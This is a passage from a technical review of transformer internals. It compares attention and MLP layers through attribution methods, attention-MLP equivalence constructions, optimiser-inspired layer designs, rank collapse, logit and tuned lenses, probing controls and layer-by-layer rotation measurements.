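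The method also found the three links between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described, one running through queries, one through keys and one through values. The expected earlier heads were among the top 100 contributors in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. A component-general formula can therefore lead to a component-specific circuit, so the method's success doesn't favour either account.

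A separate check removed one component's contribution from the inputs of all later attention sublayers or all later MLP layers. UNPACK's scores predicted the resulting damage well, with average within-layer rank correlations of 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLP layers. MLP layers relied most on the embedding and early layers, while attention relied most on heads in late layers.

However, UNPACK's accounting is inexact. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large, so the method sets a minimum value for the denominator. In a check on 10 sentences without this minimum, the second "Bob" received more credit than the first. The traces also describe only what the model computed in one run and cannot be used to predict what it would do after an intervention.

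### Turning one component into the other

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that an attention head can act as a single MLP neuron. Suppose the neuron's score is $a$. The head may attend to only two positions: its own, with score $a$ and value $a$, and an added constant token, with score 0 and value 0. The head then reads out

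$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^0}\,a+\frac{e^0}{e^a+e^0}\,0=a\,\frac{e^a}{1+e^a}$$

This is SiLU, a common smooth variant of ReLU. For $a=2$, the head puts a weight of 0.88 on its own position and outputs 1.76, which it then multiplies by the neuron's value vector. If the score is $10a$ instead of $a$, the result is very close to ReLU.

The construction needs the constant token and a mask that hides every position except that token and the current one, though Huben and Morris also proved that a head's weights can approximate such a mask as closely as desired. The bilinear attention score becomes linear only if one of its two factors is constant, so every ordinary token's vector must also contain a feature with the same fixed value. Each neuron needs its own head, so converting GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, would add 36,864 heads to the existing 144.

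Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, go in the other direction and write an attention head as an MLP. If $X$ holds the vectors of all tokens so far and $x_t$ is the current one, then

$$o_t=\sigma\big(x_tW^{(1)}(X)\big)W^{(2)}(X),\qquad W^{(1)}(X)=W_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top},\quad W^{(2)}(X)=XW_VW_O$$

For a given context, this is exactly a two-layer MLP with one hidden unit per token. The equation regroups the usual attention formula without approximation. However, the "weights" $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ change with every new token, and when $\sigma$ is softmax, raising one hidden unit's score lowers the activations of the others. Lu and Yang therefore mostly analyse a version with ReLU and rescaled scores. This version did about as well as softmax attention when both also had rotary position information and short convolutions. ReLU averaged 80.5 on a set of diagnostic tasks and softmax 80.2, with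 language-modelling losses of 3.048 and 3.047. Without these additions, ReLU attention scored lower on the diagnostic tasks (44.3 against 50.7) but had a lower language-modelling loss.

Lu and Yang also point out that an ordinary MLP can learn what each of its hidden units responds to, whereas each hidden unit of an attention head is tied to one token position. Their redesigned attention, HyperMLP, learns to mix these positions. With the same number of parameters, the mixing raised the average diagnostic score from 66.8 to 81.0 and lowered the loss from 3.083 to 2.996. At 1.3 billion parameters, a gated variant had an average rank of 1.9 among eight models on 16 benchmarks, compared with 4.2 for softmax attention. These gains come from giving attention a property of MLPs that it lacked, so they are also evidence that ordinary attention and MLP layers differ.

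The shared form leads to one prediction for both components. If the second matrix has rank $r$, every update lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace (for attention, this limit comes from $W_VW_O$). Lu and Yang infer from this that shrinking the value side of attention should do more harm than shrinking the query-key side. In their language-modelling experiments, shrinking the value side gave a higher loss than shrinking the query-key side with softmax (3.138 against 3.104), but a lower loss with ReLU (3.132 against 3.176).

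A third construction applies to gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, starts from an MLP neuron and lets both its query and its key depend on the current token $x$. The neuron's score is then $xQ_jK_j^{\top}x^{\top}$, a bilinear form like an attention score. Storing a full matrix for every neuron would take too much memory, so Breslow replaces each $Q_jK_j^{\top}$ with a rank-1 matrix, the product of two vectors $q_j$ and $k_j$. The two formulas below compare the result with the usual gated MLP:

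$$\text{bilinear: }\ \sum_j\sigma\big((x\cdot q_j)(x\cdot k_j)\big)v_j\qquad\qquad \text{gated MLP: }\ \sum_j\sigma(x\cdot q_j)\,(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

The bilinear version applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$ to the product of the two readings, while the gated MLP applies it to one reading before multiplying. Suppose the readings are 2 and −1 and $\sigma$ is ReLU. The bilinear version gives 0 in either order, but the gated MLP gives −2 in one order and 0 in the other, so the roles of query and key are not symmetrical. Gated MLPs therefore resemble attention but are not equivalent to it. Breslow reports no experiments and calls the idea an interpretive framework. The resemblance still qualifies the contrast between bilinear and linear scores, because a gated MLP also multiplies two readings of the stream. But both readings come from the same token, so the gated MLP moves no information between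 positions.

Each construction preserves the difference between attention and MLP layers in another form. Huben and Morris's attention head imitates a neuron by ignoring the rest of the context, Lu and Yang's MLP has different weights for each context, and Breslow's attention compares a token only with itself. Huben and Morris do show that attention can, in principle, perform the computation of an MLP layer within a position. Whether training would find such a solution with reasonable resources is an empirical question.

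### Layers as steps of an optimiser

Another group of arguments treats attention and MLP layers as steps toward a shared objective. Each step changes an energy, a single number that depends on the current vectors. *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) defines one energy for attention and another for MLP layers.

The interaction energy depends on how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another:

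$$\mathcal{E}(X)=\sum_{i,j}e^{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}$$

Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is proportional to $\sum_j x_je^{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}$. Zimin and colleagues use a measure of distance that divides this sum by $\sum_j e^{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}$, which gives a softmax-weighted average of the tokens. The head's output in the "river bank" example, (2.46, 0.27), is this gradient at "bank". Real attention also has learned query, key and value matrices, which Zimin and colleagues treat as a change of coordinates and a modification of the gradient.

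The potential energy depends on each token separately:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)=\sum_i\sum_{\ell}v\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad v'=\sigma$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the entries of a vector. Since the derivative of $v$ is $\sigma$, the gradient at each token is the MLP's nonlinearity applied to that token's vector. The MLP's two weight matrices again change coordinates and modify the gradient.

The standard layer takes the two steps in turn, which numerical analysts would call Lie–Trotter splitting, while Pythia's parallel layer corresponds to an Euler step. In the optimisation view, these two common designs are therefore different ways to approximate the same equation.

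The weak point of this argument is that it puts no restriction on the learned matrices. In the MLP example, the exact gradient of the potential energy, taken through the same keys, would be 2(1, 1) = (2, 2), because the gradient points along the matched key. The layer wrote (0, 2) because its value differed from its key. If the value were (0, −1), the layer would write (0, −2), which points away from the gradient. Optimisers also rescale gradients with matrices, but the matrices they use normally guarantee a step in the right direction. A trained layer's matrices don't have to meet that condition, and if arbitrary matrices are allowed, any MLP layer counts as a modified gradient step, even one with random weights.

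Whether attention raises or lowers $\mathcal{E}$ also depends on its matrices. With identity matrices, attention moves tokens towards similar tokens and raises $\mathcal{E}$, whereas a negative value matrix would push them apart. Zimin and colleagues therefore don't claim that transformers consistently raise or lower a fixed energy. They describe optimisation algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers". Each layer also has its own matrices, so a 12-layer model takes one pair of steps on each of 12 different objectives.

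### How the redesigned models performed

If a layer resembles a step of gradient descent, a better optimiser might suggest a better layer. YuriiFormer uses Nesterov's accelerated method, which keeps a velocity $V$ as well as the state $X$. The attention half of a layer becomes:

$$X^{\text{in}}=X+\mu V,\qquad V'=\beta V+\gamma\,\mathrm{Attn}(X^{\text{in}}),\qquad X'=X+V'$$

The layer looks ahead along its current velocity, updates the velocity with the attention output and then moves. The MLP half repeats the procedure, with learned values of $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each half. A simpler method, heavy-ball momentum, leaves out the look-ahead. Zimin and colleagues trained 12-layer and 24-layer models on the same batches and compared their best validation losses, in nats per token:

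| Update rule | TinyStories, 12 layers | OpenWebText, 12 layers | OpenWebText, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no momentum | 1.107 | 3.014 | 2.770 |
| Sequential, no momentum (standard) | 1.106 | 2.990 | 2.758 |
| Sequential, heavy-ball | 1.083 | 2.925 | 2.705 |
| Sequential, Nesterov | 1.078 | 2.920 | 2.702 |

The Nesterov version also raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from 30.0% to 31.8% with 12 layers and from 35.5% to 36.8% with 24 layers, with standard errors of 0.5 points.

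The comparison is uneven. Both 12-layer versions are counted as having 123.6 million parameters, but the momentum models also learn a separate table of starting velocities with 38.6 million more. In *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, Gai, Huang and Wu (2026) found a similar improvement for YuriiFormer on OpenWebText, from 3.008 to 2.941. To test the effect of parameter count, they also widened a standard transformer to the size of their own model, TMMFormer, which has a more flexible momentum rule. This closed about 40% of the gap between the two on TinyStories. Extra parameters may therefore explain part of YuriiFormer's improvement, but probably not all of it.

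Gai and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement. Heavy-ball momentum alone lowered the OpenWebText loss to 2.945, nearly as low as YuriiFormer's. A layer modelled on Adam, the most common optimiser for training neural networks, helped less, reaching 2.991. One modelled on RMSProp, which rescales each coordinate but has no momentum, reached 3.015, slightly worse than the standard transformer. So the useful part is the velocity, a second stream that carries earlier updates forward. Such a stream could help even if attention and MLP outputs are not gradients of anything.

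One of Zimin and colleagues' variants subtracts the attention and MLP outputs from the velocity instead of adding them, yet it reached a loss of 1.080 on TinyStories, close to the Nesterov version's 1.078. The weights can adapt to either sign during training, so loss comparisons cannot show whether a layer moves up or down an energy function. The experiments support momentum as a design choice, but they did not measure either energy in a trained model.

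### The free-energy account

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, had already proposed a more exact account, but only for attention. They hold all other tokens $h_i$ still and ask how one token $z$ should move. Each other token pulls on $z$ like a spring, and the combined quantity is the Helmholtz free energy from physics, with temperature $T$:

$$F^*=-T\log\sum_i e^{-\lVert z-Wh_i\rVert^2/2T}$$

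If $z$ and all the vectors $Wh_i$ have the same length, the squared distance between $z$ and $Wh_i$ depends only on their dot product. One step of gradient descent then adds a softmax-weighted average of the $Wh_i$ to $z$. Attention with a residual connection does the same, with the old vector as the current solution and the head's output as the step. For several heads, Ren and colleagues average the free energy over the heads' subspaces.

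The two accounts agree on which way a token moves, because lowering this free energy also moves it towards similar tokens. But Zimin and colleagues use one energy for all pairs of tokens, while the other account uses an energy for one token, given the tokens before it. Under the shared energy, "bank" should affect "river" as much as "river" affects "bank". The causal mask in a language model lets only the earlier word, "river", affect the later one, so the masked updates no longer follow from the shared energy. The energy for one token doesn't have this problem.

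The free-energy account has a stricter requirement that the value matrix be a multiple of the combined query-key matrix, so the same matrix determines where the head attends and what it writes. The induction head is hard to fit into this scheme because it finds a position by the token before it and copies the token at that position. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real value matrices are more flexible. They also define no energy for the MLP layer. When they add momentum to the model, they use the MLP output in place of the gradient.

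The experiments used models of 30 to 160 million parameters. Both momentum versions trained faster than standard attention at every size, and the Nesterov version was fastest. An approximation to Newton's method, which also uses curvature information, did consistently worse than standard attention. So optimisation theory does not reliably predict which layer design will work, which is what we would expect if the link is an analogy.

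### One objective with two kinds of step

If we accept both of YuriiFormer's energies, their sum, $\mathcal{E}+\mathcal{F}$, gives attention and MLP layers a single objective, but this is weaker than a shared mechanism. The attention step changes how tokens relate to each other, while the MLP step changes each token on its own. Either step can also raise the other's energy. For example, an attention step that lowers $\mathcal{E}$ by 1 and raises $\mathcal{F}$ by 2 increases the total by 1.

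The sum of the two energies is also weak evidence of a common objective, because we could form such a sum for any two processes that each lower some quantity. For the claim to be informative, the total would have to fall across the layers of a trained model, and fall by more than it does in a model with random weights. Even this would not show that the layers improve the prediction, because neither energy is the next-token loss that the iterative inference hypothesis uses.

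### Rank collapse in pure attention

In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved a theorem that limits how alike attention and MLP layers can be. In a stack of attention sublayers without residual connections or MLP layers, the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector as depth increases. The matrix that holds them then has rank one, and the positions become indistinguishable.

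The convergence is very fast. If $r_l$ measures how far the vectors after layer $l$ are from being identical, the theorem bounds each step by a cube:

$$r_{l+1}\le C\,r_l^{\,3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the size of the weights. With $C=1$ and a starting distance of 0.5, the distance is at most 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. If the weights or the initial differences are large, the bound may exceed the starting distance, and then it doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks.

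The cube comes largely from the bilinear score. When every position can attend to every other, as in the theorem, two positions get different outputs only if they distribute their attention differently. The difference in attention depends on the product of a difference between queries and a difference between keys, so it shrinks with the square of $r_l$. The values that attention averages also become more alike as $r_l$ shrinks, which adds the third factor of $r_l$.

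Residual connections can prevent the collapse because they carry each position's old vector past the averaging step. MLP layers can slow it by magnifying small differences between vectors. Another attention sublayer of the same kind would do neither.

The theorem is consistent with Huben and Morris, whose attention-only transformer keeps its residual connections. Because residual connections alone can prevent the collapse, the theorem does not prove that a transformer needs MLP layers. It shows a clearer difference between attention and residual connections than between attention and MLP layers.

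## Reading intermediate layers with lenses and probes

The mathematical arguments don't establish how a prediction develops inside a trained model. If iterative inference is right, the residual stream should hold a usable guess after most layers, and most layers should improve that guess. Researchers look for it with lenses and probes. Whether the guess seems to improve gradually depends on which tool they use and how they average over prompts.

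### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, from attention and the MLP together. Starting from the state after layer $l$, the model's output logits are

$$\text{logits}=\mathrm{LN}\Big(x^{l}+\sum_{k=l+1}^{L}F_k\Big)W_U$$

The logit lens drops the sum, as if the remaining layers wrote nothing:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{l})=\mathrm{LN}(x^{l})\,W_U$$

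For the text "The capital of France is", the lens might rank "the" first after layer 3, "London" after layer 7 and "Paris" after layer 10. These rankings show an improving prediction only if the intermediate state stores words in the format the output step decodes. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the method's critical limitation.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the assumption fails in several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top-ranked word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its output was not interpretable before layer 21. The logit lens was also systematically biased toward some words. At most layers of GPT-Neo, its average prediction differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits, while the average outputs of a small and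 a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

One cause is that the later layers' updates don't average zero, so dropping them removes a constant that the model may rely on. Another is that the stream's format drifts with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{l})=\mathrm{LN}(x^{l}A_l+b_l)\,W_U$$

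Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the lens's output matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. Because the target is not the true next word, training does less to teach the lens facts that the model lacks. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to converge smoothly towards the final output.

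"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. It finds the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens, replaces the state's value along each one with its average, and measures the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, so the lens relies on features that the model uses. But the model itself may not form the lens's guess at that layer, because no component has to turn the state into a distribution over words before the end.

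### Whether each layer lowers the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues derived an expansion for image classifiers that gives a more direct test of refinement. For a single layer with input $x$ and a small update $F$, it reduces to $\mathcal{L}(x+F)\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+F\cdot g$, where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss from applying the final classifier directly to $x$ and $g$ is its gradient. If $g=(0.5,\,0)$ and $F=(-0.2,\,1)$, then $F\cdot g=-0.1$, so to first order the loss falls by 0.1 even though most of the update is perpendicular to the gradient.

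Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in Pythia 6.9B on about 16 million tokens. The cosine was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but this is far more than chance would produce, since only 5% of pairs of random vectors of the same dimension had a cosine below −0.0006.

The result supports a weak form of iterative inference. The cosine's sign is very consistent, but a cosine of −0.05 means the gradient's direction accounts for only 0.25% of the update's squared length. The rest may prepare information for later layers, which this loss does not measure. Each cosine also covers a whole sequence of 2,048 positions, so a layer could help at some positions and hurt at others. Random vectors are a lenient baseline because hidden states vary mostly along a few dimensions, which could make even unrelated vectors from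 one model look similar. Pairing each update with the gradient from a different text would be a stricter baseline.

For the comparison between components, the main problem is that $F$ combines attention and MLP outputs:

$$F\cdot g=F_{\mathrm{attn}}\cdot g+F_{\mathrm{MLP}}\cdot g$$

A total of −0.1 could come from two terms of −0.05, or from −0.3 and +0.2. The measurement therefore does not test the shared-objective claim, which requires both terms to be negative on average.

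### Splitting a word's score among components

Direct logit attribution does separate the components. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens to individual components. To explain why a model prefers word $y$ to word $y'$, a researcher takes the direction $w$ in the stream that favours $y$ over $y'$ and measures how far each output points along it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

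$$\operatorname{logit}(y)-\operatorname{logit}(y')=\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w\cdot e+\sum_i w\cdot a_i+\sum_l w\cdot m_l\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ are the head outputs, $m_l$ are the MLP outputs and $\rho$ is the final normalisation's scale in that run. The study applied it to models that infer a label from examples in the prompt. Attention in the last six layers pushed towards the answer. The late MLP layers pushed about a sixth as strongly the other way, towards the label that had appeared most often. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carried half of the direct effect and 46 carried 80%.

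*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found the opposite signs in a model told not to use a certain word. In the late layers, the MLPs raised the forbidden word's logit by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it failed, while attention lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. Both studies are consistent with late attention carrying what the prompt calls for and late MLP layers favouring a default answer, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

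Direct attribution, like the plain sum of outputs, leaves out a component's effects through later ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced multiple-choice answers in DeepMind's Chinchilla model to 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, whose direct effects accounted for almost all of the model's performance. One further head had little direct effect but was crucial because it directed the attention of the heads that write the answer letter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that later components can also reverse the sign of a contribution. If a head's output favours the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it, a linear reading of that output cannot detect the head's role.

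### Frequent words early, fitting words later

The most detailed lens study of how predictions change with depth is *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026). They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) predict the next token, and recorded the tuned lens's top-ranked token after each layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", made up more than 75% of these top predictions after the first layer but about 33% of the final ones. Around 80% of the first-layer predictions of these ten tokens changed by the end. When the first-layer prediction was a token outside the thousand most frequent, it changed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine" because the model predicts common words when little context is available, and deeper layers replace them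 with words that fit.

The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. To test whether the tuned lens is itself biased, they retrained it with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction.

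This makes one kind of bias less likely, but the pattern could still come from the lens itself. A lens trained to match the final output will predict common words when the state contains little information about that output, because those words are the most likely. Its learned vector $b_l$ could produce these predictions even if the stream encoded none. Training a lens on states from which the context had been removed would show how much of the pattern comes from the lens alone.

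Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction became the top-ranked token. Both models below have 32 layers, and the figures are approximate averages.

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| One-token fact | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

For three-token facts in Pythia, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This makes sense for an answer such as "New York City", where the first word makes the others easy to predict. The fact results cover only correct answers. Multi-token answers needed more layers than one-token answers when the models recalled a fact correctly, but not when they recalled it wrongly.

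The early appearance of determiners is harder to interpret. If the lens predicts "the" by default, it is right from the first layer whenever the answer is "the", even if the model has not yet computed anything relevant. Tokens that depend on context are therefore better evidence of how the model uses its depth.

Gupta and colleagues found two stages in how models answer multiple-choice questions. All the valid options rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the model, and the later layers chose among them. An experiment without a lens supports the first stage. They took the vector at the answer position from a run in which the model judged a sentence's sentiment and patched it into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The lens predicted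 the depth of this switch well in three of the four models but not in Llama3-8B. The experiment shows at what depth the state fixes the set of possible answers, but not how suddenly the model picks one of them.

### A fixed layer for multiple-choice answers

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that this choice happens at a particular depth. They gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question. After each layer, they ranked the option letters by their logit-lens scores. If $\bar r_l$ is the average rank after layer $l$ of the option that the model finally chooses, the hard decision layer is where this rank improves most:

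$$l_{\mathrm{HDL}}=\arg\max_l\,(\bar r_{l-1}-\bar r_l)$$

A random order would give an average rank of 2.5. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank, one layer earlier → at this layer | Lens accuracy before → after → at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% → 87% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% → 63% → 80% |
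| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% → 56% → 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% → 68% → 76% |

The definition always picks out a layer, since even a nearly straight line has a steepest step, so the size of the step matters. In Qwen it is large. The order was close to random at layer 24, but at layer 25 the average rank over 100 questions was 1.01, which means that the final answer was in first place for 99 of them. In the other three models, many answers were still unsettled after the hard decision layer, and accuracy rose by another 8 to 17 percentage points.

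The layer was the same on most datasets and did not change when the number of options varied between three and five. Fine-tuning changed it in one of eight comparisons, from layer 23 to layer 18 for Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

Ranking letters with a lens doesn't show whether layer 25 chooses the answer or converts an earlier choice into a letter. A test with Roman numerals as labels is consistent with the second possibility. On the same questions, Qwen's accuracy after layer 25 was 70% with letters but only 57% with numerals, although its final accuracy was 72% with letters and 77% with numerals. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that earlier layers may represent an option in another form, such as "second". They made no interventions, so the evidence for commitment comes only from the lens.

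Their result is compatible with the two stages Gupta and colleagues describe. If all four letters rise together from rank 10,000 to the top of the vocabulary, their order may not change, so ranking them only against each other can miss the first stage. Ranking them within the whole vocabulary reveals that stage, but averaging those ranks over many questions can make sudden choices look gradual.

### What an average over prompts hides

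Suppose ten prompts each jump from a 0% to a 100% probability for the correct word, the first at layer 1, the second at layer 2, and so on. Compare them with ten prompts that each gain 10 percentage points at every layer:

| Probability of the correct word after layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that jumps at layer 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that jumps at layer 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
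| **Average of the ten jumping prompts** | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| **Average of the ten gradual prompts** | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The averages are identical, although every jumping prompt has a probability of either 0% or 100% at each layer. A smooth average is therefore no evidence of gradual integration. A sudden rise in the average is more informative, because the average can rise by 60 points in one layer only if at least one prompt rises by at least that much there. The two cases differ in the largest step within each prompt, which is 100 points for every jumping prompt and 10 for every gradual one.

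Predictions for real prompts settle at different layers. For each multiple-choice question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top prediction in Pythia 12B stopped changing. This layer tended to be later for questions that the model had learned later in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. Any average over such questions therefore combines curves that change at different layers.

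Ranks can also mislead in the opposite direction, changing abruptly while scores change evenly. If the correct word starts 3 logits behind its rival and gains 0.5 at each layer, it ties at layer 6 and leads at layer 7. The rank jump in the hard decision study could partly reflect close scores of this kind. To rule this out, the study would need to report the gaps between logits.

Researchers must therefore show gradual change within single examples, using a continuous quantity such as the difference between two logits. To compare attention with MLPs, they also need readings before and after each sublayer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) took such readings with the logit lens, before attention and before the MLP in each layer, to find where a model that counts letters suppresses the correct count.

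### Information that a lens or probe misreads

A lens is biased towards information that is already in output form. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token the model relies on later may never rank near the top. An induction head, for example, relies on a record of the preceding token. Measuring how far each layer rotates the residual vector avoids this bias because it doesn't use a vocabulary.

A probe can look for any property, in any format, but a powerful one may learn the task itself. Suppose a probe labels "walk" as a verb. It may have read the word's grammatical role from the model's state, or it may have recognised the word and memorised the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe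 on these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising. Its selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 95% on real labels and 70% on random ones has a selectivity of 25 points, and gives better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes at similar accuracy.

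The random-label check assumes that only the probe can learn random labels. This assumption seems to fail in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the language model to output the label. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the study, which contradicts the study's other results.

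A control must also preserve any shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning would help a model when patched into another run. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. To keep that shortcut available to the controls, the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls. A study that compares layers needs a control at every layer, because a rise in accuracy could otherwise mean only that individual words have become easier to recognise.

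Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's states and measuring how much the predictions worsen. One way to remove a property is to train a linear probe for it, erase the direction the probe relies on, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. In BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened the predictions. Erasing directions can damage other information too, so the test also needs a control that erases random directions.

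### Which component wrote the information

A probe on the residual stream reads the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier attention and MLP layers, so it cannot show which of them produced a value. If the state has a value of 3 along the probe's direction, attention may have written all of it, attention may have written 1 and the MLP layer 2, or the value may have been in the embedding from the start.

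Readings before and after each sublayer help locate where information comes from, but they can still mislead. Suppose a linear probe is trained to detect whether a verb agrees in number with its subject. The state at the verb already contains the verb's own number, and an attention head copies the subject's number there. The probe still fails, because agreement is an XOR-like function of the two values. The MLP layer then compares them and writes the result, and the probe succeeds. This suggests that the information came from the MLP layer, even though the comparison required the subject's number from attention. A nonlinear probe could have succeeded before the MLP layer and pointed to attention instead, so the apparent source depends on the probe's power.

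Probing each component's output separately, before it joins the residual stream, shows what that component wrote, but not what it depended on from earlier components or whether later ones use that output. Answering those questions requires intervening on individual components, so a probe for successful word assembly, such as Busigin and Pinter's, is more informative alongside separate patches to attention and MLP outputs.

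## Measuring how activations change from layer to layer

Researchers use lenses and probes to look for something specific in the residual stream, such as a word or a grammatical property. They can also measure the size, direction and spread of the changes from layer to layer. It is hard to infer a mechanism from these statistics, because two updates with the same statistics can carry different information.

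### Three ways to use depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons why adding layers to a language model lowers its loss. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a more abstract representation from the one below, for example moving from syntax to meaning to reasoning. In procedural assembly, the activations follow a smooth path and each layer moves them one short step along it, so extra layers only make the steps finer. In ensemble averaging, many layers make noisy estimates of the same change and their errors partly cancel, so extra layers make the combined estimate more accurate.

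| Regime | What happens in a deeper model | Neighbouring updates | Loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Early layers stay the same and new levels follow them | No clear prediction | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Each update gets smaller | Point in similar directions | Falls as $1/\ell^3$ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Each update gets smaller | Largely unrelated | Falls as $1/\ell$ |

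Here $\ell$ is the number of layers. Procedural assembly is the closest of the three to iterative inference, and is what we would expect if layers were steps of an optimiser. Ensemble averaging is also a component-general account, but in it the layers share a target without building on one another.

### Angles between successive states

Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer rotates the residual vector:

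$$\theta_l=\arccos\frac{x^{l-1}\cdot x^{l}}{\lVert x^{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert x^{l}\rVert}$$

A layer that adds (0, 1) to the state (2, 0), for example, changes it to (2, 1), which rotates it by about 27 degrees, or 0.46 radians. The measurements used 4,800 web documents containing about two million tokens. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers rotated the state by nearly 90 degrees. Most middle layers rotated it by much smaller angles, which were similar from layer to layer.

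To find out how many tokens followed this pattern, Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 angles as one point and plotted the points along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed two clusters. One held 99.6% of the tokens and lay near an ideal case with a rotation of 0.45 radians at every middle layer. The other 0.4% lay near a case in which the state stops changing after the first few layers. Every token they checked in this small cluster was the first in its document.

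The 99.6% is the share of tokens that resemble the even case more than the early stop. Some of these tokens may still have unequal angles, because a plot of two directions leaves out any variation in the other 22. But if simple tokens needed fewer layers, as compositional assembly predicts, many more of them should have stopped early.

In Pythia models of different depths, the average rotation per middle layer fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last layers kept their large angles. Liu and colleagues infer that deeper models make finer changes instead of adding new kinds of change. The deeper Pythia models are mostly wider too, so they differ in more than depth. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, except that OPT's last layer did not rotate the state much on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that OPT's last few layers together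 perform a fixed operation.

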